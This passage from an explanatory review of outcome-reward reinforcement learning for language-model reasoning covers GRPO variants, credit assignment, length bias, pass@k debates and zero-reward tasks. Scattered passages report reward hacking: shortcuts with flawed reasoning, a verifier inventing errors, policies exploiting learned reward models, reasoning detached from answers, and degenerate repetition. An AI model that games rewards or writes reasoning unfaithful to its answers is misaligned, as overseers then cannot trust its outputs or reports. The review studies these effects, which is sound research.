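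But the theorem applies to the average over all flawed reasoning, not to each kind of flaw. Suppose that of 100 responses to the harder problem above, three are sound and succeed, 20 take the shortcut and two of those succeed, and the other 77 are flawed in other ways and fail. Before division by $\sigma$, sound responses get an average weight of +0.95 and flawed ones −0.03, as the theorem requires. The 77 failures pull down the average for flawed reasoning, but the shortcut still gets +0.05 because its 10% success rate is above the 5% rate for all 100 responses.

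To test the idea, Wen and colleagues changed a common measure called Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ responses has the right answer. Their version, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if its reasoning is also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcome rewards. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, the original model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K as $K$ grew, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every $K$ up to 1,024. The effect was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on a third, which has many physics problems.

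Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model judge the reasoning in each response several times, compared three voting rules and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. The requirement that reasoning be complete may still favour the trained model, because a solution that omits steps can fail even if everything in it is right. Part of the gap could therefore reflect how fully each model writes out its work.

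Their own training run also limits the claim, because the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found less improvement. In three models tested before further training, 20% to 40% of correct responses contained flawed reasoning, according to a 32-billion-parameter judge. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on outcome rewards, accuracy rose, but the share of correct responses with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. The two studies used different models and judges, which could explain why their trends differ. In both studies, many correct responses still contained flawed reasoning after training.

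Ding and colleagues also found that flawed successes were most common on problems the model rarely solves, where, based on the two cases above, training should encourage them. When they penalized every flawed success as a failure, accuracy on AIME 2024 improved more slowly at first but ended higher. FAPO compromises by giving a sound success a reward of 1, a flawed success 0 and a failure −1. With the group's mean as the baseline, a flawed success gets a positive weight while failures outnumber sound successes, and a negative weight once sound successes outnumber failures. For the 100 responses above, FAPO's rewards lower the shortcut's average weight from +0.10 to +0.02, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

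FAPO scored higher than ordinary outcome training at nearly every checkpoint on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of graduate-level science questions. However, it needs a detector for flawed reasoning, and many existing models were too strict, with some flagging trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter detector on labels from the larger judge, so it may have learned the larger model's mistakes.

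### When the model doesn't need its reasoning

A model may also write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 kinds of automatically checked puzzles with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They cut the reasoning off after every token, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. The reasoning has zero causal importance if the original answer is just as probable without it. They also removed any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning, gave the reasoning to a second model, and checked whether that model reached the same answer with and without seeing the question.

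Outcome training lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second score on 17. On matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy rose while the reasoning shrank to vague plans. Where both scores ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better. On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, both scores reliably increased. The declines may therefore matter less for competition mathematics, where models need their reasoning.

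Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to train on a few good worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The other was to add the two scores to the outcome reward, which preserved accuracy. But scoring the reasoning text can make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer, which some developers give as a reason not to grade it.

### Proofs

In a proof, the final result is usually part of the question, so there is no answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs as correct. They therefore trained a verifier to give whole proofs a score of 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they have minor errors or gaps, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its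 score came to theirs.

The same problem then arose with the verifier. Its reward depended only on its final score, so it could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score even if the errors it reported weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported errors were real and justified the score. Adding the meta-verifier's assessment to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier, without making the scores less accurate.

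The proof-writing model must also assess its own proof. The proof's score makes up 76% of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment 24%. A worthless proof thus earns up to 0.24 if the model rates it worthless and nothing if the model gives it full marks. A proof with minor errors earns up to 0.62 if the model rates it accurately and at most 0.50 if the model rates it perfect. The model therefore has an incentive to look for errors and fix them before it finishes.

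As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each proof many times and the meta-verifier check every reported error. This process labelled the proofs automatically, and its labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier's judgment. The results took a lot of computation, with a pool of 64 proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each and up to 16 rounds of revision. Shao and colleagues compare the system with other companies' models but not with the same model trained on final answers, so it is unclear how much the verifier contributed.

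DeepSeekMath-V2 uses GRPO and does not reward individual steps. Shao and colleagues still use a single score, but they base it on the whole argument instead of only the answer.

The reasoning in a formal proof can be checked without a learned verifier. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so an unsound proof cannot earn the outcome reward. In Kim and Yun's 2026 experiments, rewards for individual tactics could therefore improve credit assignment but could not make accepted proofs sounder.

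### Long wrong answers

The original form of GRPO divides each response's loss by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this weakens the penalty on long wrong responses. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time and sometimes takes one of two routes that never succeed, one 1,000 tokens long and the other 10,000. At the token where the routes diverge, both should get a weight of −0.4. After the division, the short route gets −0.0004 and the long one −0.00004. Training discourages the short route ten times as strongly, so the remaining failures tend to be longer. Among correct responses, the division favours short ones.

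If a route has a fixed length $L$, the average weight at the token that starts it is

$$\frac{\text{success rate of the route} - \text{success rate on the problem}}{L}.$$

The sign is still right, but a worse route can be penalized less than a better one. A 1,000-token route that succeeds 30% of the time gets −0.0001, a larger penalty than the hopeless 10,000-token route gets.

Liu and colleagues' correction, *Dr. GRPO*, divides by a constant instead of by response length, and it no longer divides by the standard deviation. They compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, so the length bias does not explain all of the growth. But GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward began to level off, and on the test problems Dr. GRPO's incorrect responses were much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. Five open-source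 implementations of PPO also divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. This division may therefore have caused some of the growth in length that other teams took as a sign of better reasoning.

Results from other groups fit this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct responses alone with training on incorrect ones alone, and found that removing the length bias did not change the accuracy trends. The bias may therefore affect length more than accuracy.

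Another correction divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in the group counts equally. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), a report from Alibaba, uses this version partly to penalise long, poor outputs properly. A group of long responses still gets a smaller update per token than a group of short ones.

### Padding and needless checks

Even without the length bias, outcome rewards do little to encourage brevity. On average, they don't discourage filler that leaves the chance of success unchanged, and they encourage a long check that barely raises it. If a 2,000-token check raises the chance of success from 95% to 96%, it has an advantage of +0.01, and training encourages it regardless of its length. A length limit or an explicit penalty for long responses changes this because longer responses can then earn less reward.

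Wen and colleagues also apply their theorem to length. If long responses are correct more often than short ones, the same algebra gives long responses a positive average weight. They suggest that this explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained without worked solutions beforehand, wrote longer responses as training went on. They also suggest that a preference for length may cause needless reasoning on simple problems. The theorem applies to any trait that is more common in correct responses, whether or not the trait involves logic.

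*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared mixtures of step and outcome rewards on small models. Reasoning was most verbose after training on step rewards alone and more concise after training on outcome rewards alone. A mixture with 90% of the weight on step rewards gave the highest share of logically valid solutions, 60%, but the test had only 45 questions.

Needless checks are harder to identify. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero re-examined its work more often than its base model did, but that responses containing these checks were not necessarily more accurate. The checks may still have helped, because a model may check its work more often when a problem is hard or something has already gone wrong. A fairer test would compare success rates with and without the check, starting from the same prefix.

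## Why were outcome rewards enough for long reasoning chains?

Since 2025, developers have used outcome rewards to train models that write solutions tens of thousands of tokens long. This is surprising because each response gets at most one bit of feedback, spread evenly over all its tokens. Even Zhang's survey of methods for finer credit describes uniform credit as a crude approximation that works, at least for shorter trajectories.

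### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known demonstration that outcome rewards can be enough for long reasoning chains. (These are not the Guo and colleagues who developed Segment Policy Optimization.) The DeepSeek team started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a 671-billion-parameter model straight from pretraining. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried.

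DeepSeek's reward had two equally weighted parts. For the accuracy reward, DeepSeek compared the final answer to a math problem with the known answer, or ran the model's program on test cases. For the format reward, it checked that the model had put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. Neither part depended on the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these tasks because its policies had learned to exploit such models.

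Each update used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 updates, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. The program generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the last batch the model had been updated 15 times since generating them. The proof that uniform credit matches the true advantages on average therefore strictly applied only to the first of every 16 updates.

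The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the answer was chosen by a vote among several responses. The finished model also scored 95.9% on 500 MATH problems and 75.8% on the science questions of GPQA. Newer models have passed these scores, but the rise on AIME still measures how much outcome rewards improved a model from a given starting point.

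Responses grew longer throughout training. The model began to check its work, to try other approaches and, at one stage, to write "wait" much more often. Guo and colleagues attribute the longer reasoning to the model's own adaptation. But they also doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Some of the growth therefore depended on the length limit, and the length bias in GRPO's original loss may also have contributed.

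DeepSeek-R1, the company's general-use model, went through several further stages and reached 79.8% on AIME, only 1.9 points above R1-Zero. An intermediate version, which had first learned from a small set of readable worked solutions, scored just 59.0%. Most of the mathematical ability seems to have come from outcome rewards. Outcome rewards were enough for this model, but it is unclear whether they were the fastest way to train it, because DeepSeek did not publish a run of the same size with finer credit assignment.

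### What other developers use

Most published reports describe algorithms that compare each response's reward with the rewards of a group of responses to the same prompt. The 2025 reports on Alibaba's Qwen3, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and Mistral's Magistral all name GRPO or a close variant. For its M1 model, MiniMax kept the group-relative advantage but changed how the loss treats tokens whose probability has shifted since sampling. Moonshot AI derives its algorithm for Kimi k1.5 and K2 differently, but also compares each response's reward with the group's mean. DeepSeek still used GRPO for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025.

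Some of these runs also reproduce the R1-Zero result at other labs. Mistral raised its medium-sized model's AIME 2024 score from 26.8% to 73.6% without training it on another reasoning model's solutions. The largest Qwen3 model's score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 updates on 3,995 problems, although it had already been trained on long worked solutions.

Reports from 2026 show little change. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of models from the software company JetBrains, describes a GRPO variant in which generation and training run at the same time. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applies GRPO to whole conversations that include tool use and discards groups in which all rewards are equal.

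The main exception is ByteDance's Seed team, which used both DAPO and the critic-based VAPO for Seed1.5-Thinking. None of the training methods in these reports rewards individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Developers do use dense signals when they merge several specialised models into one. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, learns from teacher models that score every token, but many of those teachers learned their skills through reinforcement learning.

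Developers mostly give practical reasons for dropping the critic. *QwenLong-L1.5*, which trains on documents of up to about 120,000 tokens, calls a value network computationally prohibitive because the compute for attention grows with the square of the input length. When a document is too long to read at once, its model reads one chunk at a time and takes notes, and the notes and final answer all receive the same advantage.

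*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of DeepSeek's report, adds a comparison of PPO and GRPO on competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active at a time. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$ but came close to it at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic only supplies a baseline, so this is further evidence that its token-by-token predictions added little.

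Many developers have also removed a dense reward that earlier systems used. PPO, as usually applied to language models, subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token for drifting from the starting model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, these penalties add up over a response and may discourage long reasoning. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead. Recent large open systems have converged on omitting it altogether, according to *Mellum2 Technical Report*.

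OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not disclose how they assign credit. OpenAI says it trained its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, but not whether it rewarded intermediate steps. It published influential research on process reward models in 2023, so outsiders cannot assume that it rewards only final answers.

The agreement among open developers is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they read each other's reports. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes an outside researcher who calls R1 "quite influential". Some teams may have adopted GRPO because DeepSeek had shown it worked, without testing alternatives at scale.

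Some recent work is returning to critics, for reasons that have little to do with credit assignment. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO can't update until the slowest response in a group has finished, by which time the others may be out of date. *Li$^{2}$SAO* (2026) identifies the same problem and combines group-relative training with a critic. Both papers deal with agents that use tools, where one attempt can take far longer than another.

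### The model already succeeds sometimes

GRPO learns from a problem only if some responses in the group succeed and others fail. DeepSeek's base model met this condition early. Its average success rate was 15.6%, and if every problem had that rate, at least one of 16 responses would succeed 93% of the time. The real share of useful groups was lower, because the model usually solved some problems and almost never solved others, but there were still plenty of groups to learn from.

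*DeepSeek-R1* traces these early successes to pretraining. The data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could reinforce the good ones. Rewards were also easy to earn on the 22,000 science questions used to train R1, which offered between four and eight options, so a random guess would be right at least one time in eight.

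*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) makes the stronger claim that training of this kind only selects among solutions the base model could already write. It compares models before and after training on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of $k$ attempts. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but their base models scored higher when $k$ was large. The base models could also already produce the trained models' reasoning paths. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, introduced new reasoning patterns.

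An invented pair of problems shows how both results can hold at once.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average with one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average with 256 attempts | 99.7% | 61% |

Training has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, while nearly losing a rare solution to problem B.

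Pass@k can overstate reasoning ability because a model with many attempts can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. When Wen and colleagues also required sound reasoning, the trained model still outperformed the base model on AIME. But hand checks in the original pass@k study found that the base model had reached some correct answers to hard problems through sound reasoning, so guessing doesn't explain all of the base model's successes.

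Other replies report that training produced abilities the base model lacked. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 updates on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the base model failed in every attempt. Improvements were largest where the base model was weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks where it was already strong, pass@k at large $k$ stayed flat or fell. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) taught a model invented text operations, then rewarded it for correct results on chains of two. The model learned to chain more operations than it had practised. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can give a model abilities its base lacks.

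If training mostly selects among responses the base model can already produce, a better way of choosing among them should bring similar gains without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with a procedure that repeatedly rewrites parts of a response, favouring versions that the base model gives a high overall probability. The procedure needs no checker, but it generates much more text per answer. On several benchmarks it came close to GRPO-trained versions of the same models, and on some it did better. This supports the view that the gains on those benchmarks came mainly from selection.

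The pass@k dispute is about the limits of a model's ability, but learning from outcome rewards requires only an occasional success. Training on problems that the model sometimes solves may also lead to new skills, by raising its success rate on harder problems from zero to a level where a group of responses is likely to include a success. An initial success rate explains how learning could begin, but not how equal credit for every token reinforced the right ones in a very long successful response.

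### Most of the text hardly matters

A 20,000-token response may contain far fewer than 20,000 important decisions. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps had little or no advantage. They also found that values estimated from fresh continuations became more accurate later in a response, which they attribute to the longer context leaving the model less freedom in what it writes next.

Those responses were short, but *Thought Anchors* (2025) did a similar analysis on the much longer reasoning of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It sampled 100 continuations from each sentence, with and without that sentence, and found that a few sentences had an outsized influence on the answer. Many of them set out a plan or abandoned an approach.

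Some evidence suggests that the important places in a response are not so rare. Wang and colleagues' test of critics divided each response into eight intervals, and the estimated chance of success changed in about half to two thirds of them. A single influential line is enough to change the estimate over an interval, and some of the changes were sampling noise, but a typical long response probably contains more than one important place.

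If only a few steps matter, success depends less on luck because fewer things have to go right. But this doesn't help uniform credit, because if 20 steps in 1,000 affect the answer, the other 980 receive weights that are pure noise. The noise stays manageable mainly because, as explained earlier, tokens that the model was almost sure to write hardly affect the update.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a paper from the Qwen team and Tsinghua University, measured how uncertain models were at each token of their reasoning. More than half of the tokens were almost completely predictable. The most uncertain fifth included many words that open a new line of thought, such as "suppose" or "however", which the paper calls forking tokens.

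If these tokens carry most of the useful signal, leaving the other 80% out of the update should not reduce accuracy. The paper tested this. On Qwen3-8B, training on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens worked about as well as training on all of them. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it did better by 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025. Training on only the predictable 80% gave much worse results. The prediction could easily have failed, so these results are some of the best evidence that the effective number of decisions is far below the number of tokens.

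However, the mask selects tokens where the model's prediction is uncertain, and these tokens don't necessarily affect the answer. For example, a model may assign similar probabilities to two phrases that mean the same thing. The improvement on the larger model might also come from keeping the policy more random, so that it explores for longer.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined which tokens a model chooses differently after training. At most positions, the base model and the trained model gave almost the same probabilities. When the trained model chose a small fraction of the tokens in text that the base model otherwise wrote, accuracy rose towards that of the trained model. Letting the base model choose a similarly small number of tokens was enough to ruin the trained model's solutions. These swaps are direct causal evidence that changes at relatively few positions can produce most of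 the gain.

### Long responses can recover from mistakes

Even if few of the decisions in a long chain are important, the chain will rarely succeed if every one of those has to be right. Suppose a solution contains 500 important decisions and the model gets each right 98% of the time. It then succeeds about once in 24,000 attempts. If the model corrects four out of five mistakes, the effective error rate falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the success rate rises to 13%. A group of 16 responses would then contain at least one success about nine times out of ten, instead of almost never.

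Starting again has a similar effect. A model that tries five independent approaches in one response, each with a 10% chance of working, solves the problem 41% of the time if it recognises the approach that worked. Early mistakes also do less damage, because the model still has a 34% chance of success after the first approach fails, so that failure has an advantage of only about −0.07. Mistakenly rewarding or penalising a false start therefore matters less than it would in a short solution.

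The same freedom makes the final reward harder for a critic to predict. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that a partial response is a poor guide to the final reward in long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. The true value of a partial response already accounts for such corrections, but a critic has to learn to predict their effect.

These calculations fit R1-Zero's success after the fact. They also suggest that a model which already checks its work and backtracks should gain more from outcome rewards than one which doesn't, and this can be tested. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) compared two 3-billion-parameter models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Before training, Qwen2.5 already verified its results and backtracked more often than Llama 3.2. After the same training,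 Qwen2.5 reached about 60% accuracy and Llama 3.2 about 30%.

After fine-tuning on examples of such behaviour, the Llama model improved to about Qwen's level when trained with outcome rewards. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as those with correct ones, so it is unlikely that Llama had simply lacked knowledge of the solutions. However, trial and error helps more in Countdown than in most mathematics, so the size of the effect may differ on other mathematical problems.

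*First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching a first candidate answer to mathematics problems. This apparent self-correction mostly confirmed the first answer and seldom changed it. Training on solutions with more of this reflection mainly made the first answer more accurate. The study doesn't measure corrections made before the first answer, such as dropping a bad substitution or repairing a sign. In their paper on Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues observed self-checking in DeepSeek's base model before any reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning seems to have amplified a habit learned in pretraining.

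### Averaging over many responses

The random errors from uniform credit shrink as training uses more responses, and large runs use millions. By the earlier calculation, a step that raises the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point has to appear about 2,400 times before its effect is as large as the noise. If a general habit, such as checking a result by substitution, occurs in half of R1-Zero's responses, it reaches that count within ten updates.

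A step that helps with only one problem appears far less often than one that helps with many. R1-Zero made 1.6 passes through its training data with 16 responses per question, so an average question got about 26 responses. Even a step that appeared in all 26 would have to change the chance of success by about ten percentage points for its effect to match the noise. Averaging therefore favours habits that help on many problems over solutions to particular ones. This agrees with the behaviour Guo and colleagues describe, but nobody used this calculation to predict it beforehand.

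The largest published test of scale is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Its recipe, ScaleRL, has no critic and gives each response a single advantage. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased, and a curve fitted to the early part of a run predicted the rest, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Many design choices, including how to normalise advantages, mainly changed how quickly accuracy approached its ceiling.

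Batch size also affected the performance ceiling. Runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while still improving on problems like those in training. With batch size fixed, using more responses per prompt and fewer prompts made little difference. Both results fit the idea that averaging matters, although large batches may also help because they contain a wider range of problems.

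ScaleRL confirms that noise from uniform credit need not stop progress in a long run. It didn't include a comparison with finer credit, so it doesn't show how much compute the noise wasted. Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that the waste may be large. In their view, collecting more samples makes more sense than perfecting each update when a system starts from random behaviour. But a language model is already capable when reinforcement learning starts, so they would spend more of the compute on making each update accurate. VinePPO's results on short solutions support this.

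Qwen3 gained 15 points in 170 updates, so training doesn't always need thousands of updates to overcome the noise. Averaging is probably necessary, but it can't explain on its own why some models learn so quickly.

### The necessary change may be small

If the model already has most of the skill, training may only need to strengthen a few general behaviors. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the result of training on about 1,200 problems. Test accuracy kept rising after the model could solve the training problem almost every time.

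One problem can't teach much mathematics, so the model must have had most of the ability it needed before this training. Much of the gain came from correcting the format of its answers, because the base model had been losing many points by not presenting them in the way the checker required. The paper attributes only 8.6 of the 37.6 points to something beyond this correction.

Experiments on update size lead to a similar conclusion. The Thinking Machines experiments with small adapters left open whether a denser training signal would need larger ones. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) used outcome rewards to raise a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on grade-school math problems by training just 13 parameters. Supervised training on worked solutions, which provides a signal at every token, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to perform equally well. This would be expected if an outcome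 score conveys little information and the model needs little. However, grade-school problems are easy for this model, and the hardest competition problems may require more.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to correctness and measured the gain on 500 MATH problems. Its results are the strangest and need the most caution.

| Reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
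| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Agreement with the majority of responses | 27.1 points |
| Only incorrect answers | 24.1 points |
| Random | 21.4 points |
| Correct format | 13.8 points |

A random reward contains no information about which response was better, so credit assignment can't explain the 21.4-point gain. The paper attributes it to clipping, which treats likely and unlikely tokens differently and so reinforces what the model already tends to do. Without clipping, random rewards no longer brought a reliable gain. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, and those solutions were more often correct. The share rose to over 90% during training. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked this tendency, gained little or nothing from random rewards.

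Memorised test problems may have added to the effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each of the 500 MATH problems, and the model completed 54.6% of them word for word. It could not do this with problems published after its release. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved accuracy but random ones did not.

This makes it unlikely that R1-Zero would have succeeded with just any reward, but it also weakens much of the evidence for the other explanations. The experiments on forking tokens, one-example training and tiny updates all relied mainly on Qwen models. Their results may partly reflect how much mathematics and how many of the test problems were in Qwen's pretraining data.

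## When do outcome rewards stop teaching, and what helps then?

Most explanations of why outcome rewards work assume that the model sometimes gets the answer right. A GRPO group in which every response is wrong contributes nothing to the update. If each response is correct with probability $p$, all $G$ responses in a group are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$.

| Success rate | All wrong, 16 responses | All wrong, 64 responses | All wrong, 256 responses |
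|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 77% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 97% |

Larger groups don't produce more correct responses for the same amount of computation, even though they look better in this table. Four groups of 16 contain as many correct responses on average as one group of 64. The model can still learn from outcome rewards, though slowly, as long as its success rate is above zero, but no amount of sampling helps if the rate is zero.

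### Discarding groups without a signal

*DAPO* (2025), the refined version of GRPO that served as a baseline in several earlier comparisons, keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect response, and samples more problems until the batch is full. Every update then uses the same number of informative groups.

DAPO discards most of the text it generates on very hard problems. On problems with a 1% success rate, it has to generate about 6.7 groups of 16 responses to keep one group, so it throws away about 92 of every 108 responses. The hard problems also get a small share of the batch. If half of the problems have a success rate of 50% and the other half 1%, the harder half supplies only 13% of the groups that DAPO keeps.

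*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for favouring problems of medium difficulty in this way. The imbalance arises because every problem gets the same number of responses. Filtering alone doesn't cause it, since the harder problems would supply the same 13% of informative groups without filtering. Reinforce-Ada adapts the number of responses to each problem, so that more of the hard ones yield a signal. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's sampling but increases the advantage of rare correct responses to hard problems. Both methods still need at least one correct response.

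### A task the model never solves

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) chose a task on which their model produced no correct responses. The model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph, which has several branches extending from a centre. The prompt lists the connections between numbered nodes and asks for the path from the centre to the end of one branch. For example, if the list contains 97–81 and 81–252, the path from 97 to 252 is 97, 81, 252.

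The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes each. A model that followed a random branch without error would succeed one time in ten. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded, which suggests that it couldn't reliably trace even one branch of that length.

They tried four training methods with five responses per problem:

- Dr. GRPO, which is GRPO without division by response length or by the standard deviation
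- VinePPO, which estimates the value of each prefix from fresh continuations
- progress rewards, which credit a step for raising a helper model's chance of success
- a best-of-N objective, which aims for at least one correct response among several and so encourages variety

None of the four methods solved a hard graph. All four worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, and VinePPO needed fewer updates there than Dr. GRPO. A basic programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on hard graphs. Lack of training time didn't seem to be the problem either. Resampling made updates with VinePPO and progress rewards about five times slower, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained these two methods for about five times as long as the others.

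### Why finer credit was also zero

Every continuation that VinePPO sampled failed, so the estimated values before and after each step were both 0, which made each step's advantage 0. Prakash and Buvanesh tried sampling more continuations, but this did not help. Their standard setting of three continuations per prefix can also easily miss a low success rate, because a prefix needs a success rate of about 21% to have an even chance of producing at least one success.

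Progress rewards failed at first for the same reason. The original helper, which took the best of four attempts by the untrained model, never solved a hard graph either. Prakash and Buvanesh then trained two better helpers. One was trained on graphs with five branches of five nodes and solved about 65% of the hard graphs, while the other was also trained on hard graphs and solved about 85%. With these helpers, about 50% and 60% of the step advantages, respectively, became nonzero, but the model in training still never solved a hard graph. Its responses often degenerated into characters or words repeated until they reached the length limit.

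They believe the helpers were too different from the model in training, but they didn't test this. The helpers may also have been too strong to tell good steps from bad ones. Each helper again took the best of four attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 65% success rate gets at least one right about 98% of the time.

The rewards could also explain the repetition. A wrong step lowers the helper's chance of success and earns a penalty, whereas a string of repeated characters may leave that chance unchanged and earn nothing. If most of the model's real steps were wrong, repeating characters would have earned a higher reward on average than attempting a real step. Every outcome reward was 0, so the outcome rewards did not discourage the repetition.

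The best-of-N objective failed even on the five-by-five graphs, which Dr. GRPO could solve, so the absence of rewards can't be its only problem. Prakash and Buvanesh blame very large penalties when failure is almost certain. By their formula, however, the weight on a failure stays between 7 and 8 at any failure rate when $N = 8$, and only the weight on a success grows without limit. The cause may therefore be a shortage of successes, because nearly every update then makes the model's wrong answers less likely without reinforcing a correct one. GRPO avoids this by giving zero weight to a group in which every answer is wrong.

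### Mixing in easier problems

Adding easier graphs to the training data solved the problem without any change to Dr. GRPO. But only some easy graphs helped.

| Graphs mixed in equal parts with the hard ones | What the model learned | Solved hard graphs? |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | A search that also worked on larger graphs | Yes |
| Two branches of five nodes | To try two branches and then answer | No |
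| Five branches of two nodes | To look up the destination in the list | No |
| All three kinds | To solve every kind in the mixture | Yes |

In both unsuccessful mixtures, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half. Easy problems with only two branches can be solved by trying both. In those with two-node branches, the destination is directly connected to the centre, so the model never has to follow a branch and turn back.

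The successful mixture probably worked by raising the success rate on hard graphs above zero. The first helper had trained only on five-by-five graphs and already solved 65% of the hard ones. Once a model succeeds occasionally, outcome rewards can teach it to succeed more often. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the easier graphs teach routines, such as following one branch to its end before trying the next. A search over a few routines is much smaller than a search over all possible tokens.

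Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including problems of every available difficulty, because it is hard to know in advance which easy ones teach a useful routine. The evidence comes from only one small model and one artificial task, where the same procedure solves the easy and hard versions. A hard mathematics problem, however, may need an idea that no easier problem in the training set contains. The approach also requires some problems that the model can already solve. They deliberately excluded training on worked solutions, which might also have overcome the barrier.

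### Rewarding points on a reference solution

A worked solution can also supply a signal when the model never reaches the answer. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, use it to reward intermediate results:

1. A language model turns the reference solution into a list of points, such as an equation that the solution derives, and records which points depend on which.
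2. The program divides each training response into segments, usually four chunks of equal length.
3. Another language model, the judge, reads the response up to the end of each segment and counts the points reached so far.
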